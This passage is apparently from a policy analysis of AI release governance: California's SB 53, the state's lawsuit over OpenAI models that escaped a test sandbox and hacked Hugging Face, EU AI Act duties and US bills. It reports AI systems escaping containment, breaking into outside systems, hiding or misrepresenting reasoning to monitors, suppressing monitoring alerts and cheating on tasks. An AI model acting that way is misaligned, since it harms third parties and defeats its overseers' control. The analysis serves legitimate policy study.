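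Even if the tests were too short, the family would have to show that longer ones would have helped. OpenAI's framework covered dangers such as weapons and cyberattacks, but had no threshold for a chatbot that encourages a user's suicide. Running those tests for longer might not have revealed anything about the harm in this case, but other tests, such as long conversations with simulated users in distress, might have.

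First County Bank brought the related suit on behalf of the estate of Suzanne Adams, a Connecticut woman whose son killed her and then himself in August 2025. The bank alleges that ChatGPT had reinforced the son's delusions. It also alleges that Microsoft approved GPT-4o through a joint safety board. If so, this was a rare release decision that involved another company. Microsoft was OpenAI's largest investor and sold OpenAI's models, so it would have shared the cost of a delay.

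### Employees' doubts about unreleased models

By November 2026, some of the strongest doubts came from inside the companies. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), an Axios report, drew on more than two dozen sources. They said that both developers had models far more powerful than their public ones, and that many employees no longer believed the stronger models could be released safely. These models had reportedly been difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests. Researchers also described models that hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading version of it for the people monitoring them. Some insiders thought these problems were fixable, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Several feared that executives would put profit first.

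OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back "even when it costs us", and pointed to its training delay. Six days later, Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models. Amodei also announced an experimental 14-day wait between training a model that advances the frontier and using it for research to improve later models.

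Anonymous interviews cannot show how many employees share these fears, but both companies' public statements make the account more credible. The pause suggests that a developer will sometimes give up revenue without an order from a regulator. However, Anthropic can reverse the decision, and its competitors do not have to copy it.

Employees were also debating whether to keep the strongest models for internal use only. This would protect the public from misuse by customers, but as Anthropic's spokesperson told Axios, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." Restricting models to internal use would also remove the release decision, which triggers many of the safeguards in the frameworks. Anthropic's policy covers internal models, but the company has up to 30 days to publish an analysis after it determines that a model already in internal use poses significantly greater risks than the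 company has previously described.

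## The Hugging Face breach and California's reporting law

Since January 2026, California has required the largest AI developers to publish their safety frameworks and report certain accidents to the state. That July, during internal testing, OpenAI models left their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The state concluded that the new law did not require OpenAI to report the breach, and later sued the company under older laws.

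### What SB 53 requires

The Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, covers companies that train a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Many of its duties apply only to "large" developers, which also had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. The table lists the main duties of a large developer, based on the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).

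| What the developer provides | When | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| A safety framework | Reviewed every year, with important changes explained within 30 days | The public |
| A report on each new model, with summaries of its risk assessments | By the day of release | The public |
| A summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the developer sets | The state's Office of Emergency Services |
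| A report of a critical safety incident | Within 15 days of discovery | The same office |
| A warning, if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Within 24 hours | The police or another suitable authority |

A risk counts as catastrophic if a model could foreseeably help cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. The harm must come from the model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control.

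A large developer that fails to report, misleads people about these risks or breaks its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Only the state attorney general can sue. For a company just above the revenue threshold, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue. That is probably enough to make a company file a report, which costs little. It would not persuade a company to pay for a promised $10 million safeguard unless the state could prove at least ten violations. Because each company writes its own framework, the penalty for breaking it also gives companies a reason to promise less.

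The Act protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious incidents. A developer may not punish them for telling the attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible manager that its work poses a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe, or that it has broken the Act. If an employee shows that such a warning contributed to their dismissal, the company must show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal reporting channel and give anyone who uses it monthly updates. Unlike aviation's confidential reports, which mainly protect pilots from the regulator, these rules protect staff from their employer.

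The Act gives the state no power to block a release. A developer must publish a summary of its risk assessments, but it can release the model whatever the results.

### From SB 1047 to "trust but verify"

Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, had first proposed a more precautionary bill, SB 1047. It would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm and made them hire outside auditors. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* quotes his argument that "focusing only on the most expensive and large-scale models" could give the public a false sense of security.

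That argument cannot fully explain why Newsom signed SB 53 the following year, because SB 53 also concentrates on the largest models. The bigger difference is that SB 53 asks developers to disclose their precautions but sets no safety standard. The bill also became milder in the legislature. Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* reported that it had lost its audit requirement. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), amendments also cut the top fine from $10 million to $1 million, made the assessments of internal use confidential and limited some of the reportable incidents to those that caused actual harm.

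After the veto, Newsom had asked a group of experts to recommend a policy, and they proposed "trust but verify". In July 2025, *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, from Senator Scott Wiener's office, presented the expanded SB 53 as an application of that approach. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a study from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes the dilemma behind it. AI changes so quickly that a legislature acting early may lock in rules that don't work, while one that waits may leave people exposed to serious harm. Companies have much of the expertise, so the law trusts them to choose their own precautions but makes them disclose evidence that the state can check. Legislators can then use that evidence to write better rules.

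This is a sensible response to uncertainty if the evidence reaches the state. But without compulsory audits, the state depends heavily on what developers report and what employees reveal. According to the Carnegie study, California needs stronger independent evaluation and has to ensure that the government learns enough about serious incidents. Few people could do this work, and companies recruit them too. One of the study's writers has since joined the office that receives the reports, another has joined Anthropic, and one of its advisers has joined OpenAI.

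Newsom called SB 53 a blueprint for other states when he signed it, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. New York followed with the RAISE Act and Illinois with SB 315. Arnold and Llerena (2026) point out in the Institute for Law and AI's *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that all three laws define a critical safety incident identically. Any gap in California's definition therefore also exists in the other two laws.

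### Who disclosed what, and when

Hugging Face discovered the breach and made it public before OpenAI said anything. Most of the dates below come from Forlini's (2026) *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 9–13 July | The models attack Hugging Face, which detects the intrusion and shuts it down |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that an AI agent broke in, without knowing whose model it was |
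| 18–19 July | OpenAI employees start to see signs in their own systems that an agent had escaped, according to Reuters |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible |
| 27 July | Hugging Face publishes a detailed technical timeline |
| 28 July | OpenAI adds seven points, including that the models had entered accounts on four publicly available services |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes a longer report |

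According to the state's later lawsuit, *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed by the California Attorney General's Office, OpenAI has said it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it. Reuters' account differs slightly, but in both versions OpenAI's monitoring failed to detect the attack while it was happening. Hugging Face found that the models had reached five customer datasets. Axios reported in *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, nevertheless praised OpenAI's help with the investigation.

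The breach was one of several escapes. On 20 July OpenAI had described another unreleased model that left its test environment and posted on GitHub, a code-sharing site. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar incidents involving their own models soon after OpenAI's announcement.

### Why OpenAI did not have to report the breach

The state found that the breach did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*. A critical safety incident has to fit one of four descriptions:

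- Someone accesses, changes or steals a frontier model's weights without permission, and this leads to death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk becomes real and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or injury.
- A frontier model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Deception in a test designed to provoke it does not count.

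The breach injured nobody, and the known damage was far less than $1 billion, so only the description of a deceptive model could apply. Arnold and Llerena explain why even that is doubtful. The models were looking for the answers to OpenAI's test, which could be an attempt to deceive the company. But they may have used every means they could find to complete the task, without trying to hide what they were doing.

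The law's exception for tests probably did not apply, because OpenAI was measuring how well the models could hack and was not trying to provoke deception. KQED reported that the law expressly excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running, but the exception is worded more narrowly than that. Arnold and Llerena think the higher risk of catastrophe is the hardest requirement to meet. The breach did limited damage, and almost any improvement in a model's abilities raises the risk a little.

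There is a reasonable case that the breach met the requirement of increased catastrophic risk. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk mentions cyberattacks without human oversight and models that evade their developer's control, and the breach involved both. The attorney general has since argued that another loss of control could endanger any product that relies on a computer or an internet connection. If so, the breach seems to be good evidence of a higher risk. The state's two positions are still compatible, because an incident must meet every part of the description, and officials may have found no deception.

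A later incident looks closer to the law's threshold for reporting. In early October, OpenAI reported that AI agents used inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and switch monitoring off (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). If OpenAI filed an incident report about this, the public would not necessarily know, because California exempts these reports from its public records law. From 2027, the Office of Emergency Services will publish an annual anonymised summary of the reports.

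### The problem with waiting for harm

Arnold and Llerena argue that a reporting threshold based on harm produces information too late. If an AI system kills 50 people, the government will hear about it without a report from the developer. The law's description of a deceptive model does not require harm, but it has a similar flaw. An investigation is often needed to find out whether a model intended to deceive and whether the risk has grown, so the law should not make a company settle those questions before it has to report.

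The attorney general's complaint suggests that such a threshold can miss many incidents. It says OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of its AI agents more than 80 times during testing. The complaint's introduction gives examples involving websites, databases and OpenAI's own infrastructure, and mentions no injuries. A rule that requires reports only after someone is hurt would not have covered any of these examples.

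Reporting more incidents takes staff time, but not necessarily much. SB 53 requires only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description and a statement of whether internal use was involved. Even if each report took two days to write, 80 of them would take one employee about eight months. The more serious danger is that officials would overlook the important reports among the trivial ones. Arnold and Llerena cite METR's finding that AI models routinely tried to cheat on its hardest tasks, and a duty to report every attempt would overwhelm officials.

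They would instead require reports of events that are unexpected, that reveal advanced abilities in fields such as biology and hacking, or that expose a safety or security failure. Theft of a model or loss of control over it would count even if nobody was harmed. Many incidents could wait for a periodic report so that staff could deal with the problem first, but a few severe ones would need an immediate response. An agency with the power to change the details could drop categories that were no longer informative.

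Arnold and Llerena also want officials to be able to investigate. A brief description of the July breach would not have revealed how long OpenAI took to notice it, whether similar incidents had happened before, or how secure the test environment was.

### Seeing models before their release

SB 53 requires a developer to publish a report on a new model only when it deploys the model, which means making it available to outsiders for ordinary use. A model in training, in testing or in use only by the developer's staff needs no such report. These may be the models the state most needs to know about. Arnold and Llerena expect developers to be the first and most sophisticated users of their own systems, sometimes with fewer safeguards than their customers get. If companies kept their strongest models for internal use, as employees of Anthropic and OpenAI have discussed, the public reports would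 cover only the weaker ones.

The confidential summaries are meant to fill this gap, but a developer has to summarise only the assessments it has made. Arnold and Llerena warn that if a risk assessment triggers a reporting duty and the law sets no minimum for the assessment, a company has a reason to do it carelessly or not at all. Wagner found that chemical manufacturers had a similar incentive not to test their products.

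SB 53 partly remedies this by requiring large developers to describe in their frameworks how they assess and manage the risks of internal use, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. The state can penalise a developer that skips an assessment it promised, but the developer decides how much to promise. Setting a minimum for the assessment and a fixed date for the report would work better, because a company could no longer report less by looking less carefully. Arnold and Llerena would also let companies combine and anonymise some of their reports, so that a company that looks hard for problems does not suffer for finding them.

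The summaries are also hard to share. SB 53 expressly lets the state pass incident reports to the federal government, but gives no such permission for the summaries of internal use, and it restricts access to officials with a specific need to see them. These limits protect trade secrets and may make companies more candid. However, Arnold and Llerena think assessments of unreleased models are among the most likely sources of information relevant to national security, which states have little capacity to handle.

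### Calls for a stricter law

In August the Assembly's privacy committee prepared an informational hearing on AI and cybersecurity, and its background paper said the breach had intensified lawmakers' concerns. John Lindsay, OpenAI's witness at a legislative hearing, said that AI can make familiar attacks faster, cheaper and larger, and that the people protecting essential services urgently need tools of comparable power, according to a CalMatters transcript.

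On 21 August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53. Constantin's *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (2026) reports that the company wanted the law to cover models in training or evaluation and to require developers to monitor them for serious incidents. A year earlier, OpenAI (2025) had taken a different approach, urging the state to treat developers as compliant if they signed up to the European Union's code of practice or made a safety agreement with a federal agency.

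OpenAI's proposed definition of a serious incident covers only conduct that could get past another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. That would include the Hugging Face breach, but not an attack that stayed inside the developer's own network. The attorney general's complaint describes one such internal attack, in which OpenAI's agents gained administrator-level access to critical company systems. An early warning system should pick up attacks like this because they can reveal that safeguards are failing before any outsider is harmed. OpenAI also asked for stronger protection of internal controls, but that is a separate duty from reporting when those controls fail.

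An expert quoted by Fortune (2026) suggested that stricter rules might also help OpenAI keep its lead by hindering competitors. OpenAI could want both safer development and a commercial advantage. As the race model suggests, a company that has just had to pay for better monitoring has good reason to want a law that makes its rivals pay for it too.

California politicians disagree about how much SB 53 needs to change. Wiener told KQED that the law was still strong but the work was unfinished, and he later called the veto of his earlier bill a mistake. A spokesperson for Newsom told Mission Local that the state had designed SB 53 to be updated as threats evolved. In October, legislators questioned AI executives at another hearing and called for a "comprehensive" set of safeguards (Leathley, 2026, *California lawmakers call for 'comprehensive' slate of AI safeguards and regulations*). Members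 of Congress have also proposed federal rules.

### The state's lawsuit

Law enforcement officials could act without a new statute. A coalition of 15 states demanded more information from OpenAI, according to *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, from the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation in September and served OpenAI with a subpoena, a legal demand for evidence, on the 30th. He sued on 16 November.

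The announcement from the California Attorney General's Office, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), argues that the public "should not be forced to bear the cost of protecting themselves" from OpenAI's experiments. Economists would call that cost an externality. The lawsuit claims that OpenAI created a public nuisance, meaning an interference with rights that many people share, and broke California's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices.

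According to the complaint, OpenAI knew its experimental models were dangerous but tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. It allegedly missed or ignored signs in the preceding weeks that its agents had escaped, while assuring the public that it strictly controlled such tests. The state calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". Weil doubts that negligence law can cover AI behaviour that nobody yet knows how to prevent. Bonta's case is not a negligence suit, but it largely avoids that difficulty because a court would have to decide only whether OpenAI should have contained and monitored the models better, not how to make a model obedient.

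The complaint also accuses OpenAI of obstructing the investigation by answering subpoenas with little more than blog posts, other public material and a few dozen redacted messages. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 of the more than 80 losses of control.

The state wants penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each of the two OpenAI organisations it is suing. If a court treated 80 losses of control as one violation each, the penalties would total $400,000 across both organisations, less than half of the maximum fine for a single breach of SB 53. The total could be far higher if the court counted each misled customer separately. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged violations and a judge to order changes to its practices, which could matter more to OpenAI than the penalties.

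OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told Boone that the lawsuit appeared to single the company out over a problem that every major AI developer had identified. He said that since the breach OpenAI had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for recognising when agents act against its instructions or goals. He added that the company took the problem seriously and would keep working with the attorney general's office. If other developers have the same problem, that is a reason for a rule covering all of them, but it does not settle whether OpenAI took enough care.

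### Did reactive governance work?

A supporter of reactive governance could count this as a success. OpenAI identified itself five days after Hugging Face's announcement, although the state did not think SB 53 required it to. The attorney general sued within four months. OpenAI also tightened its test environments and began monitoring its models more closely before a court required it to. The investigation produced the figure of more than 80 losses of control, which SB 53's reports had not made public.

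OpenAI's disclosure of its role in the Hugging Face breach is weaker evidence than it seems, because Hugging Face had already announced the attack and someone might have traced it to OpenAI anyway. A better test is whether a company discloses incidents that nobody else has noticed. In September Reuters linked OpenAI to a previously undisclosed incident in May, in which AI agents had hijacked a German website. If OpenAI knew about it at the time, a duty to report such incidents within 15 days would have required it to tell the state by mid-June, more than three weeks before the attack on Hugging Face.

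The lawsuit may also affect what other developers disclose. Arnold and Llerena note that when reporting is voluntary, companies that share information attract more scrutiny than those that don't. A rival could respond to OpenAI's legal troubles by containing its models better, or by publishing less about their escapes. A reporting duty would make silence a violation too, but some companies might still risk it because the maximum fine is $1 million.

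Critics of the reactive approach are right that the lawsuit and the new safeguards came only after a third party was harmed. That was tolerable here because the damage was limited and OpenAI could easily pay for it. But this case is little evidence that the approach would be tolerable for an attack on a hospital network or a power grid, where the first failure might kill people and no payment could undo the harm.

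Earlier reports would have helped only if someone had acted on them. SB 53 does not let the Office of Emergency Services stop a test or order a safeguard. If the state had been warned in June, it could have asked OpenAI to contain its models better, but the attorney general would still have needed a judge's order to force the company to do so.

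## Checking AI models before release: European duties and American pledges

The European Union has gone further than California. Its AI Act, which came into force in August 2024, requires companies to assess some kinds of AI before selling them. Since August 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive, has also been able to fine developers of general-purpose models and order them to withdraw a model. The United States has no such federal law. Six large companies have promised the White House that they will hire outside auditors, and several bills in Congress would require outside review.

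### High-risk uses in the European Union

The AI Act classes some uses of AI as high-risk because they could seriously affect people's safety or rights. These include sorting job applications, marking exams, deciding who gets a loan and controlling the water supply. AI is also high-risk if it is a safety component of certain products that already need outside approval, such as many medical devices.

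The company that develops a high-risk system, or sells it under its own name, must complete a conformity assessment before releasing it. The assessment checks that the system meets the EU AI Act's requirements on matters such as training data, accuracy, cybersecurity and human oversight. Who carries it out depends on what the system is used for. The company must document its risk management and testing, and keep the documents for ten years.

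| Type of system | Who assesses it |
|---|---|
| Hiring, education, credit and most other listed uses | The company itself |
| Biometric systems, such as face recognition | The company, if it has fully followed official technical standards, and otherwise usually a notified body |
| AI in a product such as a medical device | Whoever already has to assess the product, often a notified body |

A notified body is an independent testing organisation that a national government has approved. The company usually chooses it and pays its fees.

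A maker of hiring software therefore has more freedom than Boeing, whose employees had to satisfy the FAA. A national authority can later ask for the documents and fine the company up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Skipping a test leaves a gap in those documents, but that raises the company's expected costs only if somebody is likely to read them. If a company with €200 million in turnover thinks it has a 1% chance of receiving the maximum fine, its expected penalty is €150,000, which would not persuade it to pay for a €500,000 test.

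Most of these duties were due to start in August 2026, but the official technical standards were not ready. In July 2025, more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and the AI developer Mistral, asked for a two-year pause, complaining that the EU's rules were unclear and overlapped. Amendments known as the Digital Omnibus then postponed the high-risk duties. The main dates are now as follows.

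| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Duties on developers of new general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's power to enforce those duties |
| 2 August 2027 | The same duties for general-purpose models already on the market before August 2025 |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for listed high-risk uses, such as hiring |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products |

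The delay spares companies from paying for assessments they might have to redo once the standards exist. But a company that prepared early has paid for something its rivals could put off. Systems already on sale when the duties begin are generally exempt until their design changes significantly. A company can therefore save money by launching before the deadline with less testing and then avoiding major changes, even ones that would make the system safer.

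### General-purpose models with systemic risk

The other part of the AI Act that bears on release covers general-purpose models. If a developer trains one with more than 10^25 computing operations (a tenth of California's threshold), the Act presumes that the model poses a systemic risk, meaning it could cause serious harm on a large scale. The developer must notify the Commission, test the model (including by trying to make it misbehave), reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

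The Act gives little detail on how to do this. Independent experts filled in the details in a Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but a developer that follows the Code can use it to show that it complies with the Act, while others have to justify their own methods. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

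Under the safety chapter, a developer writes a safety framework and decides in advance how much risk is acceptable. It then tests each model for four dangers: help with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. It may go ahead only if it judges the risks acceptable. It must normally send the Commission's AI Office a report on the model by the time of release. Outside evaluators must also test the model, unless it is at least as safe as one the developer has already assessed, or the developer has searched for qualified evaluators and found none.

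This goes further than SB 53, which lets developers choose which assessments to promise. Under the Code, a developer must look for all four dangers, but it still sets its own limit for acceptable risk and does not need the AI Office's permission to release the model. Because of the exemption from outside testing, thorough work on one model makes the next one cheaper to release, but developers also have a reason to describe a large advance as a small one.

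The Code's incident rules address one of the gaps in SB 53. If a model's involvement leads to a serious cybersecurity breach, the developer must report it within five days, even if nobody is hurt. The deadline is two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure and ten days for a death. An attack like the one on Hugging Face would probably qualify if the rules applied to the model involved. It is less certain that they apply to an unreleased model, because the Act's duties depend on placing a model on the EU market. The Act's preamble suggests that these duties may not cover a model used only for internal processes, as long as those processes are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights.

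### What the AI Office can do

Since August 2026 the AI Office has been able to demand documents from the developer of a general-purpose model and test the model, either directly or through independent experts. The Commission can tell the developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can fine a developer that refuses, or that breaks its duties under the Act, up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

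For a developer with €20 billion in turnover, the maximum fine is €600 million. A €10 million evaluation would be worth paying for if it cut the chance of that fine by 1.7 percentage points. Avoiding a single fine under SB 53 could not justify such an evaluation. The European fine can also apply when nobody has been hurt or no victim has come forward, which matters for the rare, very large harms that liability deters badly.

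Before it gained these powers, the AI Office mostly prepared to use them. It organised the drafting of the Code and helped produce guidance on which models the Act covers. In the first year, it also treated signatories as acting in good faith even if they had not yet carried out every commitment. That was a reasonable way to start with new rules, but it gave developers little evidence of how strict the Office would be. A company that sees almost no chance of being fined will give the €600 million little weight.

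### Suing under European law

European victims will soon find it easier to sue as well. A revised Product Liability Directive covers products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026, and it treats software, including AI, as a product. A company is strictly liable if a defect in its product kills or injures someone, causes a medically recognised psychological injury, or damages their property or personal data. The revised directive also removes countries' option to cap a company's total liability for identical defective items.

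Claimants normally still have to prove that the product was defective and caused the harm. But a court can order the company to disclose evidence, and must presume a defect if the company refuses. The court must also presume a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm. If the technology's complexity makes proof excessively difficult, claimants may need to show only that a defect or a causal link is likely. The company can try to rebut each presumption.

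These presumptions reduce the advantage of not testing. In the earlier example based on Wagner's work, a company avoided $3 million in expected testing and repair costs because victims had only a 5% chance of proving what had made them ill. It would pay for the test if their chance rose above 30%. The directive lets a company defend itself by showing that scientific knowledge was not advanced enough for anyone to discover the defect, although countries may remove this defence. The company's own knowledge is irrelevant, so it cannot defend itself by saying it skipped a test that others knew how to run.

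The directive also addresses some of the problems of long supply chains. If an American model is a defective component of a medical chatbot, the model's developer and the chatbot's maker can each be liable for the whole loss. When a manufacturer is outside the EU, victims can usually claim from an importer or another representative inside it. Free open-source software is exempt if its developer supplies it outside commercial activity, but a company that builds the software into a commercial product is responsible for defects in that product.

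The new Product Liability Directive does not cover purely financial losses or discrimination by itself. People with such claims usually have to show that someone was at fault. The AI Liability Directive, proposed in 2022, would have helped them by letting courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems. In some cases, courts would also have presumed that a company's carelessness had caused what the AI did. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Applicants rejected by faulty hiring software must therefore rely on national law and existing rules against discrimination. The software's maker assesses its own product and has no high-risk duties until December 2027. Testing the software for unfairness does little to protect the maker from lawsuits under the new directive.

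### The White House accord

Outside review of AI models at the federal level in the United States currently depends on a voluntary agreement. On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed an accord with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI. The accord covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026).

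The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the companies met the administration's AI task force. Faisal (2026), in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*, reports that each company has until the end of the year to form an internal team and hire an outside auditor, both to monitor the safety of its models. Reuters reported that minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that the companies also set a January date for board reviews. The auditors may therefore start work before the companies have agreed on the minimum controls to check.

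There is no penalty for missing the dates. The accord could still make caution less of a competitive disadvantage, because a company's main American rivals may be paying for audits too. The board reviews could also matter. At BP, people below the level that set policy made the most dangerous decisions, which helped the company avoid punitive damages. Directors who have read an auditor's warning would find it harder to say they didn't know about a danger. But anyone who later sues could also use that warning as evidence, so managers may prefer an audit that examines very little.

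Groups that signed a letter to Senate leaders, published by the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), call voluntary commitments a step forward but say that these "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to". They want compulsory, independent audits and government safety standards. Their criticism is fair when a company finds a problem that would be expensive to act on, because an auditor's report under the accord can embarrass a developer that releases a dangerous model but cannot stop the release. The White House is considering whether to give the accord legal force, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

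### Three bills in Congress

Members of Congress have proposed three main bills on the most capable AI models, and none had become law by early December 2026. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) explains that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced AI and let the government block dangerous models. The table also includes the draft that Anthropic has circulated in Congress.

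| Proposal | When review happens | Who reviews | Who can block a model | State laws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Once a year for large developers, in the July version | Independent organisations | The government | Stronger ones survive |
| MONITOR Act | Before release | Independent organisations | The government, by withholding approval | Stronger ones survive |
| SAFE AI Act | Before internal use or release | Government evaluators inside the company | The commerce secretary | Stronger ones survive |
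| Anthropic's draft | Periodically | Independent evaluators | A federal court, if the Commerce Department asks | Overrides state laws on frontier AI |

The FRONTIER Act requires the least of developers. *Congress moves at tech pace* describes the July version, which applied basic reporting duties to any developer that trained a model using more than 10^26 operations. Those with at least $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI spending over three years also had to publish a safety framework and pay for an annual independent audit. Counting spending as well as revenue is sensible, because a company can build a dangerous model before it has many customers.

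Representative Lori Trahan's revised bill no longer overrides stronger state laws, but it still sets no binding federal safety standards. A developer would have to pay for a yearly audit however well or badly it had tested its models. Extra testing would mainly help the developer earn a better report and reduce the chance that the government stopped a model in an emergency. The audit could also come months after a model's release.

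The MONITOR Act, which Senator Adam Schiff introduced on 3 December, is closer to drug approval. It would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Schiff argued in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026) that Congress had let social media companies regulate themselves and should not repeat the mistake. He also praised the idea of independent monitors inside AI companies.

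A licence can change a company's decision even if liability does not. In Ramakrishnan's example, the developer kept to the basic safety regime because moving to the advanced one would cost $15 million more than it saved in expected damages. Suppose its next model would earn $10 million a day in profit. If better safety evidence led to approval two days sooner, the developer would gain another $20 million and choose the advanced regime. This works only if the regulator approves models sooner when the evidence is better. If approval took the same time regardless, the developer would do the minimum needed to pass.

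The SAFE AI Act is the strictest of the three. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline in November, followed by a discussion draft. Because Maloy is a Republican, the proposal is the only one of the three with formal support from both parties. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies, much as the NRC's resident inspectors work at nuclear plants. They would test models before the company used them internally, so the strongest models would be covered even if a developer never released them. The models would have to meet government standards.

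A company gains less by not looking for a danger when an evaluator is on site, because the government may find it anyway. The bill would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. After an attack like the one on Hugging Face, the victim would apparently not have to prove that the developer had been careless. The developer would therefore have a reason to go beyond the government's standard if it knew of a danger the evaluators had missed. But a developer could not pay for damage beyond its assets, so preventing a catastrophe that large would still depend mainly on the standard.

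Another provision would let the Commerce Department's AI centre limit how fast a company's models gain new abilities and require meaningful human oversight of development. Hashim and colleagues say this would in effect let the centre ban fully automated AI research. For a company in a close race, such a limit could cost much more than any test. But it would also apply to rivals, so a cautious company would have less reason to fear falling behind.

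According to the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), companies would face civil penalties for violations, and the government would have emergency authority over models that pose a serious and immediate danger. The emergency authority would take effect almost immediately, but most other measures would take 18 months. Hashim and colleagues call this delay the bill's biggest problem, and it would let companies release several generations of models under the old rules.

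### Anthropic's draft bill

*Politico* published a leaked copy of Anthropic's proposal in October. Under the draft, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control. California's SB 53 has similar thresholds, but they determine what developers must assess and report rather than when the government can act.

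Under a draft bill that Anthropic reportedly pitched to Congress, independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and periodically examine each developer and its models. Developers could pay the evaluators as long as the fee did not depend on the result, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). An evaluator that found an imminent danger would have to tell the department within 72 hours of finishing its assessment.

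Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, collects the main criticisms, including that evaluators could certify themselves without meeting any official standard. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI predicts that they would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point". In a hypothetical case, a strict evaluator charges $5 million and has a 20% chance of finding a problem that delays a release at a cost of $100 million. A lenient evaluator charges $1 million and has a 5% chance of finding the same problem. Including the cost of delay, the developer would expect to spend $25 million with the strict evaluator and $6 million with the lenient one, even though neither fee depends on the result.

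To block a model, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, which would decide every question without deferring to the department or the evaluators. The court would have to consider how an order might harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, a group that campaigns for AI safety laws, objects that the draft does not tell the court to consider the harm of leaving the model available.

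These hurdles also weaken the incentive to test. A 60-day ban on sales would cost the developer in Ramakrishnan's example $600 million, at $10 million a day. The developer would accept the $15 million net cost of the advanced regime only if it cut the chance of a ban by more than 2.5 percentage points. A reduction that large seems unlikely if a court must first find that a catastrophe is imminent.

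The argument for involving a court is serious because an official who can stop a product may use that power to punish a company for political reasons. Hashim describes Anthropic as the target of "a capricious executive branch". A judge would offer some protection, and could do so by reviewing an emergency order soon after the government issued it. The risk of abuse therefore does not require keeping a dangerous model on the market while the two sides argue.

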